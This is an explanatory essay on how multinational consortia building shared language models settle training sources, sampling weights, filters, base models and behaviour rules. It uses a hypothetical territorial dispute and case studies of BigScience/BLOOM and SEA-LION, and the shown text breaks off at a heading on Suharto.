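# How multinational consortia decide what values and sources a shared model embodies

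## What a consortium has to agree on, and how it enters the model

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, called its corpus. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Single companies build most of the well-known models, but consortia build others. A consortium is a group of institutions from more than one country that build one model together, by contract or informally, and may all use the result. BigScience, an international research workshop, produced the shared model BLOOM in 2022, and AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the SEA-LION models with partners across Southeast Asia. Partners usually work together because none of them has enough text, computing time or specialists alone, and because the big companies' models work poorly in their languages.

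A consortium may have nobody with the authority to settle arguments about what the model should learn from or how it should behave, as a manager can in a company. Its members may also come from countries with incompatible accounts of the same war or border. Some existing projects and proposals leave the decision to consensus among contributors, a lead institution, governments through law, a standing set of rules about sources, or the public. Others avoid a common decision and let each country keep its own version.

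The choices are easier to tell apart with a made-up example, in which institutions from countries A, B and C build a model. A and B both claim the same island, and a user asks the finished model whose it is. The model can name A, name B, report both claims or decline to answer. A and B each have a national narrative about the island, meaning a dominant or official account, which their schoolbooks and newspapers repeat. C has no claim and mainly wants the model finished. Even if the members never discuss the island, the choices below will produce an answer.

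### Languages, sources and filters

A consortium building a corpus first lists the languages to include and the sources of text for each. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels web text by region and cultural topic, found text for every combination it checked, but some regions had more than a hundred times as much as others. If A's newspapers are online and B's are on paper, a web corpus will mostly contain A's account of the island.

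A project can also decide against using the open web. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) avoids Reddit and general Common Crawl text in favour of mostly curated, moderated material, a choice meant to keep out discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. For a border dispute, curation introduces its own bias, because official records and national libraries are where a state's version of the border is best represented.

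Next comes the filter, a program that scores documents and discards the low scorers. It looks like housekeeping. Yet filters that learn "quality" from Wikipedia and from web pages popular on Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to the research that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, and filtering also removes minority dialects and small languages that the software recognises badly. Two recent corpora show how this happens in detail:

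- *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores a page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its makers acknowledge that this marks down news with many Somali proper names. A local report from the island, full of the names of villages and bays, would suffer in the same way.
- The Hindi corpus in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) holds about 90 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its makers had Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate documents for educational value and toxicity, and then trained small classifiers to copy those ratings across the whole collection. A foreign model's idea of what is educational thus helped to select the Hindi text.

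### Sampling weights: a worked example

Once the text is ready, someone must decide how often the training run draws on each part of it. The common rule sets the share of a language, or of any other source, in proportion to its size raised to a power *a*:

share of source *i* = (size of *i*)^*a* ÷ sum of (size)^*a* over all sources

Suppose A's national archive holds 8 billion tokens and B's holds 2 billion, and the training run uses 10 billion. At *a* = 1, the shares follow size, so A supplies 8 billion tokens and B supplies 2 billion. At *a* = 0.3, each size is raised to the power 0.3, so 8 becomes about 1.87 and 2 becomes about 1.23. A's share is then 1.87 ÷ 3.10, or roughly 60%, which gives A about 6 billion tokens and B about 4 billion. At *a* = 0, every source counts equally, so each archive supplies 5 billion.

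| Power *a* | Share of A | Share of B | Passes through A's archive | Passes through B's archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 27% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Changing one number in a configuration file from 1 to 0.3 therefore moves twenty percentage points of the training run from one country's archive to the other's. The paper on the multilingual model *mT5* (2020) calls the choice "a zero-sum game". The model may memorise a small source if the run repeats it too often, and it learns a large one badly if the run draws on it too little. The mT5 team tried the three values earlier models had used, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and chose 0.3 as a reasonable compromise between large and small languages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) still used 0.3 for mixtures of up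 to 200 languages.

Boosting low-resource languages can make a model worse at large ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared settings equivalent to *a* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3 by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Moving to 0.3 improved perplexity for the low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22 but worsened it for one of the large languages from 7.47 to 8.42. The paper gave priority to the large languages and decided against the boost. A consortium whose members speak both kinds of language cannot settle the trade-off so easily.

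More capacity reduces the conflict. Dag and colleagues measured how much worse a model does on its original 12 languages when it is expanded to cover 200, with the amount of training text per language held constant. Splitting the model into 32 "experts", only one of which processes each token at a given layer, cut the decline by 83%. But even where a bigger model restored the average, they found that many of the original languages still did worse than before, so "no harm on average" could still leave A or B worse off.

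*UniMax* (2023) instead gives every language an equal share but caps the number of passes the run makes over any language's data. With a cap of two passes, B's archive would supply 4 billion of the 10 billion tokens and A's the other 6 billion, the same 60 to 40 split as before. This rule is much easier to explain to a ministry than an exponent of 0.3.

Sometimes a language's share of the corpus is copied from another model. Sampling by size would have made a corpus of eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including English, 94.3% English. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) reduced this to 89.7% to match the English share in Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta.

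A 60% share of the text may not yield 60% of the answer, because A's archive may contain fair accounts of B's claim. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a high correlation between the political content of training data and the political behaviour of models, but leaves the effect of developers deliberately changing the mix to future work.

### The base model

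The first and largest training run turns the corpus into a base model, which can continue text but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. This run is also the most expensive step, and many projects skip it by further training somebody else's base model on their own languages. Developers interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) gave mostly technical reasons for such choices. AI Singapore, for instance, used both Google's Gemma, because it handled Southeast Asian languages better, and Meta's Llama, because more software worked with it.

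The choice of base model also brings in values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Reward models score possible answers so that later training can favour the high-scoring ones. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Across 54 such prompts, the difference between the two families was of medium size. It reappeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, and further training was slow to remove it. Preferring one abstract noun to another is far from taking a position on a territorial dispute, but the results show that a base model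 has biases that can persist when a consortium trains it on its own text.

Governments have begun to treat the reuse of existing model components as a question of sovereignty. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry disqualified a team led by Naver Cloud from its national model project because the team had reused open-source components for processing images and sound. The components' licence allowed this, but The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted a model free of outside licence constraints, with weights (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) that the team had trained from scratch. If one member state of a consortium holds that view and another wants to save money by starting from Llama, they will disagree before they even discuss history.

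### Behaviour rules

In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions and rules about what it should say, decline to say and present as disputed. Some projects write these rules down. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss public model, has a charter written by its developers, who recommend placing a summary of it in the standing instructions that precede every chat. The summary has a heading for conflicts between values and includes an instruction to align with Swiss constitutional values and democratic traditions. A, B and C would have to decide whose values and traditions to name instead.

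For the island, the rule might be to report both claims, follow a named international court, or decline to answer. Without a written rule, the people who write and rate the example answers fall back on their own habits, which can depend on where they went to school.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) showed in controlled experiments that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion already in the corpus, and that preferences pass from one model to another when the second is trained on the first one's output. If that holds for territorial claims, a corpus split 60 to 40 could lead to answers more lopsided than that, and a team that saves money by generating its example answers with a commercial model would also pick up some of that model's leanings.

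### Tests and licence

Developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Nobody is likely to notice or fix a problem that no benchmark covers, and *FineWeb-CLaR* found no benchmark for 21% of its combinations of region and cultural topic. If a benchmark includes a question about the island, its writers have already taken a side in the answer key or marked the matter as disputed. Members also have to decide how much each kind of test counts. In the Korean competition, benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten experts for 35 and a group of 49 users for 25.

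The licence determines who may use and alter the finished model. Apertus carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change the model and publish the result, so a dissatisfied B could lawfully release a version that assigns the island to B. Meta's licence for Llama is stricter. It requires derived models to keep the Llama name and the largest users to get a special licence. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for Llama because his identity papers place him in mainland China. If a consortium builds on a restricted model, the licence may shut out one of its own members.

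### Who makes these decisions in practice

The interview study is the broadest look so far at how such projects run. Linåker and colleagues began with the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and added several community projects because these were missing. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes each, and sorted the projects into five organisational models.

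| Organisational model | Where decisions lie | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single company | The company's own staff | Llama, SmolLM |
| Single research institute | The institute, with influence from partners and donors | SEA-LION, OLMo |
| Several research organisations | Partnership agreements that fix each member's role | OpenGPT-X |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | A core group at or close to the sponsor | Pythia, Bielik, Aya |
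| Volunteers with a company sponsor | Working groups, with the sponsor sometimes having the final say | BigScience |

The sponsor categories overlap. The study lists Aya under non-profit sponsors in one place and company sponsors in another, understandably, since its sponsor was the non-profit arm of a start-up. More important here, few of the 14 projects are multinational consortia. The only one listed as a research consortium, OpenGPT-X, had ten partners, all of them German.

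Outsiders do most of their work after release, when they adapt a finished model or report its faults. Before release they contribute some text, software and test questions, but small expert teams handle the first training run, and Linåker and colleagues saw "relatively little open collaboration" in post-training. One reason, according to a developer at the American institute Ai2, is that partners have to agree on a collaboration before work starts, because joining later disrupts the experiments. After release, the corpus and the behaviour rules are already in place, so a country that dislikes the answer about the island can only complain or build its own version.

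This conclusion is based on successful, well-known projects. The study leaves out those that collapsed, perhaps over such disputes. It also relies on the developers' own accounts, and volunteers whom a core team overruled might describe the same projects differently.

### Legitimacy and stalls

Some member will lose, and whether it has reason to accept the loss is a question of legitimacy. The most useful vocabulary for this question comes from research on the European Union, where states have long had to live with common decisions they did not want. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asked what could create a moral duty to obey a binding decision that goes against one's own preferences. He found that such a duty can be argued from input, because the decision comes from the people it binds, or from output, because it serves their common interest. Schmidt (2010),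 in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput, the quality of the process between input and output.

For a consortium this gives three tests.

- **Who took part?** Did people from B, including speakers of its smaller languages, have a say in the corpus and the behaviour rules?
- **How was it decided?** Could B see the sampling weights and the reasons for them, object in time, and hold somebody responsible?
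- **What did it produce?** Is the model any good, and can users in all three countries live with its answer about the island?

Strength on one test does not always make up for weakness on another. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a clean process cannot make up for the lack of both. Schmidt adds that a bad process discredits the participation and results as well, as when the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting that overshadowed its real achievements. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the explanation is clear and signals that they were heard and treated neutrally and with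 respect.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar division for AI, separating outcome, procedure and structure. Structure covers who sets a system's objectives and which groups have a voice in its development. Open membership is weak evidence that a group has such a voice. Anyone may join the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, yet *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) cites an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its drafts between 2010 and 2019.

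The comparison with the European Union is limited because states can enforce their decisions, while a consortium mostly depends on its members' willingness to stay. If B has no reason to accept a decision, the project may lose B's archive.

The tests assume that somebody decides. Scharpf warned that although people who have agreed to a decision cannot complain afterwards, seeking consensus when interests conflict may block any effective solution. In model building, the usual result is a stall, meaning that the dispute isn't decided in time and a default or a staff member settles it. Suppose A insists on setting the exponent *a* to 1, B insists on 0, and the consortium's supercomputer slot begins on Monday. With no decision by then, the engineer who starts the run leaves *a* at 0.3, the value already in the file.

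## Contributors decide by consensus: BigScience and BLOOM

One way to prevent such a stall is for a model's builders to agree on its contents well before training. BigScience tried this in 2021 and 2022 with volunteers from dozens of countries and time on a French public supercomputer. They assembled ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human and 13 programming languages, and used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights.

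One reason for this approach is that speakers can judge text in their own languages. A team that cannot read Bengali has no good way to tell a newspaper from a page of spam, or to notice that a filter is deleting the newspaper. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, cite earlier research which found that multilingual web collections built without help from people who knew the languages turned out very different from what their makers intended. They also expect that speakers who help choose the text will trust the result and treat it as partly theirs.

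In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) contrast the project with a habit of "train first, ask questions later", which reduces ethics to damage control after release. They also warn of "helicopter research", in which a few distant institutions direct the building of resources for a language and keep ownership of them. On this view, the people who do the work and know the languages have the best information and the best claim to decide, as long as they decide before training.

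### Ten working groups become thirty

Some decisions were made before the volunteers joined. In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face talked with GENCI and IDRIS, the French bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer, about using its nearly 2,700 graphics processors for AI research. They soon agreed on a very large language model of around 100 billion weights. The application for computing time already listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the founding members were Hugging Face and the French language-technology community, who quickly opened the project to others. Newcomers had a say in what went into the model, but much less say in whether to build one, which computer to use and when to finish.

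The organisers started with 10 proposed working groups, based on the interests of the first participants, and invited people to found more. By the end there were 30, on subjects from data sourcing and privacy to model design, evaluation and law. The chairs of all the groups held a call every two weeks. Most other discussion took place on Hugging Face's company Slack and in comments on shared documents, which anyone could read. The organisers prioritised written discussion to include more people. They found that live meetings conveyed nuance better, but that it was very hard for participants on every continent to attend the same one.

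Before moving on, a group had to address all concerns from participants who were directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. Chairs had to make sure people elsewhere in the project knew when such a decision was coming. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) describes this process as seeking consensus "rather than unanimity", with conversations continuing until the group had addressed all major objections. A group can address an objection without giving way to it, so objectors could expect a reply but had no veto. In a few cases, the participants asked a core organiser to decide.

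In *Social Context of LLMs*, another post in the same series, the organisers describe a disagreement that "tested" the consensus process (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022). Members of several groups disagreed over which kinds of personal information to remove from web text. Removing more would protect people better, but the available tools made mistakes, and a model that never sees numbers and dates cannot learn how people write them. The groups settled on text patterns that caught email addresses, user names, internet addresses and long identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers, but left years and simple numbers alone.

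Volunteers had also built a more ambitious tool, which used language models to find names and other personal details in over 100 languages. Laurençon and colleagues explain that the project used the simpler patterns instead because the corpus was so large, nobody could fully assess the tool's effect on the text, and the slot on the supercomputer left too little time.

### The ethical charter and the licence

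The project also wrote an ethical charter to give people who disagreed a common document to argue from. The charter rests on value pluralism, which here means that members may rank moral values differently without dismissing any as unimportant. The drafters found virtue ethics, utilitarianism and duty-based ethics a poor fit because each works towards a single definition of what is valuable. They turned to the Confucian notion of harmony, in which different parties coexist and debate their views until they find a balance.

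BigScience divides the charter's values into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The intrinsic values are inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility, which matter for their own sake and are meant to last. The extrinsic values are means to those ends, and the community can replace them. For instance, building a multilingual system serves diversity, and bringing in lawyers and sociologists serves inclusivity.

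Drafting took months. Participants began with a shared brainstorming document, then alternated between live meetings, held every two weeks, and written comments. Akiki and colleagues recall that the live meetings were important because people felt strongly about how values were defined, and that getting many people involved took a lot of effort. Engagement rose once there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision.

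The project then adopted the charter by questionnaire. This reached collaborators who had no time for ethical discussions, but left less room for nuance on individual points. Akiki and colleagues do not say how many people answered or objected. The charter gives any member who disagrees with a value the right to object "at appropriate times and places".

The licence for the finished model also changed through discussion. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first idea was to forbid commercial use. Participants dropped it because they could not define "commercial", and because other features of a use were often a better guide to harm than whether it was commercial. They instead wrote a responsible-use licence that makes the model widely available but prohibits particular applications. The restrictions draw on participants' opinions, scientific evidence,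 the model's own documentation and the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

The charter covers how contributors should behave, and the licence covers what users may do with the model. Neither has rules for what BLOOM should answer when two countries disagree, which a consortium with a border dispute would need.

### How the languages and sources got in

The choice of languages depended mainly on who took part, because the project restricted the corpus to languages for which enough speakers could commit their time. The charter's immediate goal was to cover the world's 20 most spoken languages, but the final list of 46 included eight of the most widely spoken. German, Russian, Japanese and Hebrew are absent.

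To find sources, volunteers built an online catalogue and held hackathons where people filled it in together. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) describes events between October and December 2021, each lasting one to six hours. Local partners helped with some of them: Masakhane for African languages, Machine Learning Tokyo for Asian languages and LatinX in AI for Latin American Spanish. Anyone could nominate a newspaper, radio station, book collection or existing dataset. The form had fields for the source's languages, place of origin, licence, custodian (whoever owns or manages it) and any personal information it was likely to contain.

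Only 41 people submitted entries, a small number for a project of this size. By mid-December the catalogue held 192 entries, and English and Spanish made up about half of their labels for the project's target languages. Eleven of the contributors answered a survey afterwards. Six had added sources only for languages they spoke natively or at an advanced level, but three had added sources covering almost all of the project's languages, most of which they did not know at all.

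The catalogue grew to 252 sources, and participants separately proposed 456 websites to improve the geographical spread of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. These sources and websites, together with other datasets that the volunteers selected, supplied 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text taken from Common Crawl, which was the kind of source the project had set out to rely on less. Laurençon and colleagues explain that the project used OSCAR because BLOOM would have been hard to compare with earlier models without any general web text, and because the chosen sources left the project about a third short of the text it needed to make good use of its computing time.

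The resulting sizes are very uneven:

| Language | Text in ROOTS (gigabytes) | Share of ROOTS, including program code |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Arabic | 75 | 4.6% |
| Hindi | 25 | 1.5% |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 0.17% |
| Basque | 2.4 | 0.15% |
| Punjabi | 1.6 | 0.10% |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.8 | 0.05% |
| 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa together | 0.4 | 0.03% |

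The corpus has more text in Basque, which has under a million speakers, than in Punjabi, which has more than a hundred million. This partly reflects what is available online, but Basque also had its own hackathon, and three of the 11 survey respondents lived in the Basque Country. Participation had limits for the African languages, which make up nearly half of the language list. Masakhane helped look for sources, but volunteers could not nominate text that nobody had digitised.

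### How speakers set the filters

Native speakers decided how strict each filter for the web text should be, using a visual tool that showed which documents a given threshold would remove. The filters detected signs of spam and machine-made pages, such as repeated phrases, too many special characters or too few ordinary words like "the" and "of". The project used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had supplied all the settings. Those settings removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones.

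Contributors to the lists of flagged words were to keep only words that people always use in a pornographic sense, and to remove from the lists insults and every word referring to race or sexual orientation. Filtering with a broader list could have removed discussions of racism or gay life along with the spam.

By looking at samples, the volunteers also caught errors they could not have explained from summary numbers. In one set of pages, a rule against repeated lines deleted much of the real articles because the same articles appeared at several web addresses. When the volunteers removed the duplicate addresses before applying the rule, the usable text grew from 7 to 134 megabytes.

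Decisions attributed to a language's speakers may have involved very few people. In its list of contributions, the ROOTS paper credits one named Bengali speaker and one named Basque speaker with helping to choose the settings for their languages. A bug, rather than anyone's decision, limited the program code in the corpus to one family of licences, the GPL.

### What the data custodians were to do

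A separate group worked on who should control the text in the long run. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, propose a chain of roles. Data providers, such as newspapers, national libraries or the Internet Archive, supply text and can attach conditions. Data hosts store it and give model builders access. Each party passes on the conditions it received. Builders are not allowed to redistribute the text, and they may have to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed time so that they stop using anything a rights-holder has withdrawn. A stewardship organisation brings the parties together, offers standard contracts and takes advice from lawyers and advocacy groups.

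BigScience wanted its data hosts to be local. On its page for possible partners, it asked hosts to serve their data for at least a year and to turn regional norms and values into concrete terms. It was approaching organisations in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. A host close to the data providers would share their legal system and could better judge whether a request fits what they intended. The group also listed local knowledge as one of its values, meaning that local expressions of values take precedence in local decisions.

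The way the group chose these values shows both the strength and the weakness of consensus. Three co-leads wrote most of the first planning documents, and around ten people then refined the values in meetings. When the group later grew past 50, it introduced newcomers to the existing values. Jernite and colleagues themselves cite research on a "first-mover advantage", by which standards tend to protect the people who write them. Yet contributors did change the list. Participants, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, warned that fully open data can be exploitative and asked for the benefits to be shared fairly. The final list includes a right to share in the financial and social benefits of one's language and data.

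The organisers were still building this structure in June 2022. For BLOOM, volunteers had gathered the sources in a restricted area of Hugging Face's website.

### State sources, but no recorded dispute

The project's papers, charter and blog posts record no dispute over a national narrative or a state source, though the ROOTS corpus contains enough material to have caused one. It includes *Mann Ki Baat*, the Indian prime minister's radio address, in nine languages, and releases from India's Press Information Bureau in ten. Both sources include text in Urdu, which is also the national language of Pakistan, and India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. The corpus also has more than 300 times as much text in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, as in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

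Laurençon and colleagues raise a concern about consent and privacy in WuDao, a web collection that makes up a significant part of the Chinese text. The catalogue shows the same priorities. Volunteers recorded government organisations as the custodians of 17 of the 192 entries. The form they filled in had detailed questions about licences and personal data, but none about whose account of events a source gives.

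Several things may explain the apparent lack of argument. Adding a source to a catalogue doesn't remove anyone else's, so a volunteer who dislikes one government's press releases can nominate another newspaper. People joined as individuals, not as delegates of their countries, so nobody had to defend an official account. For some well-known conflicts, the corpus included only one side's main language, such as Arabic but not Hebrew. BLOOM was also a base model, so nobody had to write down the right answer to a question about a border. Arguments may also have taken place in calls or on Slack without being reported in a paper. BigScience is therefore good evidence that volunteers can agree on privacy rules and spam filters, but hardly any evidence about what happens when they disagree about a war.

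### How many people took part

Published figures for the size of BigScience differ by a factor of more than three.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 600, from 50 countries | Researchers, early in the project | BigScience, page for data custodians |
| Over 900, from 50 countries | Researchers and communities | BigScience, ethical charter |
| Over 1,000, from 60 countries and more than 250 institutions | Researchers | Laurençon and colleagues |
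| Over 1,000, from 66 nations and 250 organisations | Contributors | Linåker and colleagues |
| Over 1,200 | People who registered and got access to the project's channels | Akiki and colleagues |
| 365 | People with a traceable contribution to what the project released | Akiki and colleagues |
| 308, in 38 countries | Traced contributors on a map of residence | Akiki and colleagues |
| 24 | Replies to the closing survey | Akiki and colleagues |

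The figures probably differ partly because the first two come from pages written while people were still joining. The rest of the difference depends on what each source counts. Registering took little effort, and fewer than a third of those who registered made a contribution that the organisers could trace. The 38 countries are places of residence, so a Nigerian researcher living in Paris counts for France. The larger country totals may count origin or affiliation instead, though the sources do not define them.

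The figure of 365 contributors is the most useful for judging who decided, and it is still large. The largest group of them lived in the United States. The survey is much weaker evidence because it drew only 24 replies, 2% of those registered, and people who had stopped participating or lost an argument were probably the least likely to answer.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

The first objection is that consensus worked only because a company supported the project. Linåker and colleagues note that Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, and the French government subsidised the project's time on the supercomputer. The organisers largely concede the point. Akiki and colleagues write that when a bottom-up project had to make decisions by fixed dates, Hugging Face often solved the problem by dedicating resources to it. They find it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved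 as much without those resources. Two Hugging Face employees worked as programme managers, one full-time and one part-time, and the organisers recommend that similar projects fill such posts early. They also tried to spread authority by recruiting chairs from different backgrounds. But BigScience met on Hugging Face's Slack, stored its text on the company's site and relied on its staff to meet deadlines, so it had something close to a lead institution even though contributors decided by consensus.

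The supercomputer slot also constrained the schedule. Ideally, the groups would have set rules for handling data, then searched for sources, then cleaned and analyzed the data, and used the analysis to improve the rules. The corpus deadline did not allow this, so the groups worked in parallel, with what Akiki and colleagues call "more or less success". They attribute much of the difficulty to the project's novelty and hope that others can plan the order of work better.

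Critics can also call BigScience a slow committee, and the survey gives them some support. Respondents rated communication within groups very well but communication between groups much lower. Latecomers struggled to find their way among so many channels, and most suggestions for the future were for slightly more steering, a chance to join earlier and more funding. The organisers agree that a smaller team could have trained a multilingual model with existing web text, a few modelling groups and some engineers, but reply that such a team would have missed the goals of responsibility and inclusion for which they started the project. Nobody who answered ruled out joining a follow-up, and almost 70% said they would.

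Respondents also criticised the dominance of English, but Akiki and colleagues say only that it "might be difficult to change". That dominance is a serious weakness in a procedure that depends on people raising concerns. A Wolof speaker who writes English slowly has the same right to object as a native English speaker, but is less likely to win an argument in a long comment thread.

BigScience never became a legal entity because setting one up would have taken too long, and staying informal let people from industry join without much oversight from their employers. Without legal status, the project could not pay contributors or buy licences for text. A country whose best archives charge a fee would have been at a disadvantage, even if it sent many volunteers.

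### BigCode, Masakhane and newer projects

BigScience wound down after its closing workshop in May 2022. BigCode, a follow-up project on models for program code, released the StarCoder models in 2023 and 2024. Code prompts many disputes about licences but few about history, so BigCode is a poor test of how consortia handle national narratives.

Masakhane, a grassroots organisation in which African researchers build language technology for African languages, is closer to the ideal of speakers in charge. People who know the languages decide what to build, without first having to convince a larger project that those languages deserve the effort.

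Working in the open from the start remains rare, but Linåker and colleagues name Marin as a newer project that goes further than BigScience in one respect. Marin shows its whole research process from the first day and has the community review changes to its code. Outsiders can therefore see decisions being made, though this openness does not settle whose view prevails.

### The island under consensus

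Suppose institutions in countries A, B and C copy BigScience's procedure. A sends 40 volunteers and B sends three. B's language is included because its three speakers commit their time. At the hackathon, A and B each nominate their own national archive, and nobody objects, since both can go into the catalogue. B's speakers then set the filters for B's text and keep some local newspapers that a foreign team would have filtered out. So far, B has done better than it would have with a corpus scraped from the web.

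A and B first disagree over the sampling weights. A's archive has 8 billion tokens and B's has 2 billion, and B asks for equal shares. A objects that this would weaken the model in its own language. Both sides are directly affected, so the group has to address both concerns. The value of local knowledge doesn't help with the dispute over the island, because the island is local to both. The principle of harmony is more useful because it suggests that the model should report both claims, and A and B might even agree to that. But they would have to write it down as a behaviour rule and teach it to the model in post-training, which BigScience's charter and licence did not cover.

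The group still has to set the weights. After three calls, A has answered B's objection at length without changing position, and the supercomputer slot begins in a week. The chairs ask a core organiser to decide. She works for the institution in C that obtained the computing time, and she chooses 60 to 40. B's objection stays in the comments on the shared document, where anyone can read it.

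## A lead institution decides: SEA-LION, Latam-GPT and Aya

BigScience turned to a core organiser when its members could not reach consensus. Other projects give one member the final decision from the start. This lead institution raises the money, employs the engineers, picks the base model and runs the training. Its partners supply text, test questions and advice.

The main argument for this arrangement is that it gets a model finished. A training run depends on hundreds of small decisions taken in the right order, and people who share an employer can take most of them quickly. Everyone also knows whom to hold responsible if the model is bad. The partners arguably give up little, since a ministry in a small country has more use for a model that works well for its citizens than for one vote in fifty on a sampling exponent. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) cites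 SEA-LION as evidence that cross-country efforts work "when governance is centralized and resources are deep".

Latin America has also seen a joint technology project fail. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, recalls that South American governments announced a shared fibre-optic network in 2009 to send less of their internet traffic through the United States. The governments disagreed, ran short of money and never built it. UNASUR, the union of states behind the plan, collapsed in 2019.

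### SEA-LION's first corpus

AI Singapore, which builds SEA-LION, is based at the National University of Singapore and brings together government economic agencies and academics. In December 2023 Singapore put 70 million Singapore dollars, about 50 million US dollars, into two years of the wider research effort that includes SEA-LION. Outside organisations join by contract with AI Singapore. According to a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the partners include government bodies and firms from across Southeast Asia, along with Google, Sony, Amazon Web Services and Alibaba. Each partner has only the rights in its own contract, and there is no common assembly where partners could outvote the engineers.

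AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch, which few teams in the region had done. One of its main reasons was copyright, because a team that adapts another model usually cannot find out what text it was trained on. About 13% of the corpus was in Southeast Asian languages, 64% was in English, and the rest was Chinese text and code. Most of the corpus came from the internet, and the team adjusted the mix to better reflect the region's languages.

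Southeast Asian content makes up 13% of SEA-LION's training data, compared with about 0.5% of Llama 2's. On that basis, Fulcrum's *The SEA-LION Can Roar*, a commentary by a researcher at a Singapore institute, credits SEA-LION with 26 times more Southeast Asian content, but this figure compares shares rather than amounts of text. CDOTrends' *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically* puts SEA-LION's corpus at 981 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion, so the advantage in actual text was closer to twelve to one. One institution achieved this still large gain without asking ten governments to agree on a formula.

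### Somebody else's choices

AI Singapore later stopped relying on its own base model. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that it now offers versions built on four outside models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Most developers in the region were already building on outside models to save money. The Carnegie study counted 35 language models made for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Until 2022 they all relied on American base models, but in 2024 a quarter of the new models were built on Qwen.

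A team that adapts a base model inherits the original developers' decisions about languages, sources and filters, which are often unpublished. The team can add training text but cannot remove what the base model was already trained on. The differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, described earlier, show that some inherited leanings survive further training.

The choice of base model also matters for territorial disputes in Southeast Asia. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei all have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's. Chinese regulators review AI models before release, and Fulcrum notes that answers on sensitive political topics must embody the "core values of socialism". The Carnegie Endowment raises the concern that Qwen comes with politically filtered views, and adds that Chinese-language text could bring the same bias into any other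 model. A user in Hanoi would want someone to test whether a Qwen-based SEA-LION leans towards China on the disputed islands. Offering several base models is a partial remedy, since that user can choose the Gemma version. But AI Singapore, whose country has no claim in the South China Sea, chose which bases to offer.

Some assumptions a model inherits from its base model are harder to test than its position on a border. The Carnegie study gives the example of *kedaulatan*, the Malay word for sovereignty. Its root refers to an aura of power attached to a ruler, and scholars argue that in precolonial Malaysia a ruler's prestige mattered far more than bounded territory. A model that learned about sovereignty mostly from English will probably treat *kedaulatan* as an exact equivalent of the English word and assume that every island has always had one owner and fixed borders.

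### What the models said about Suharto

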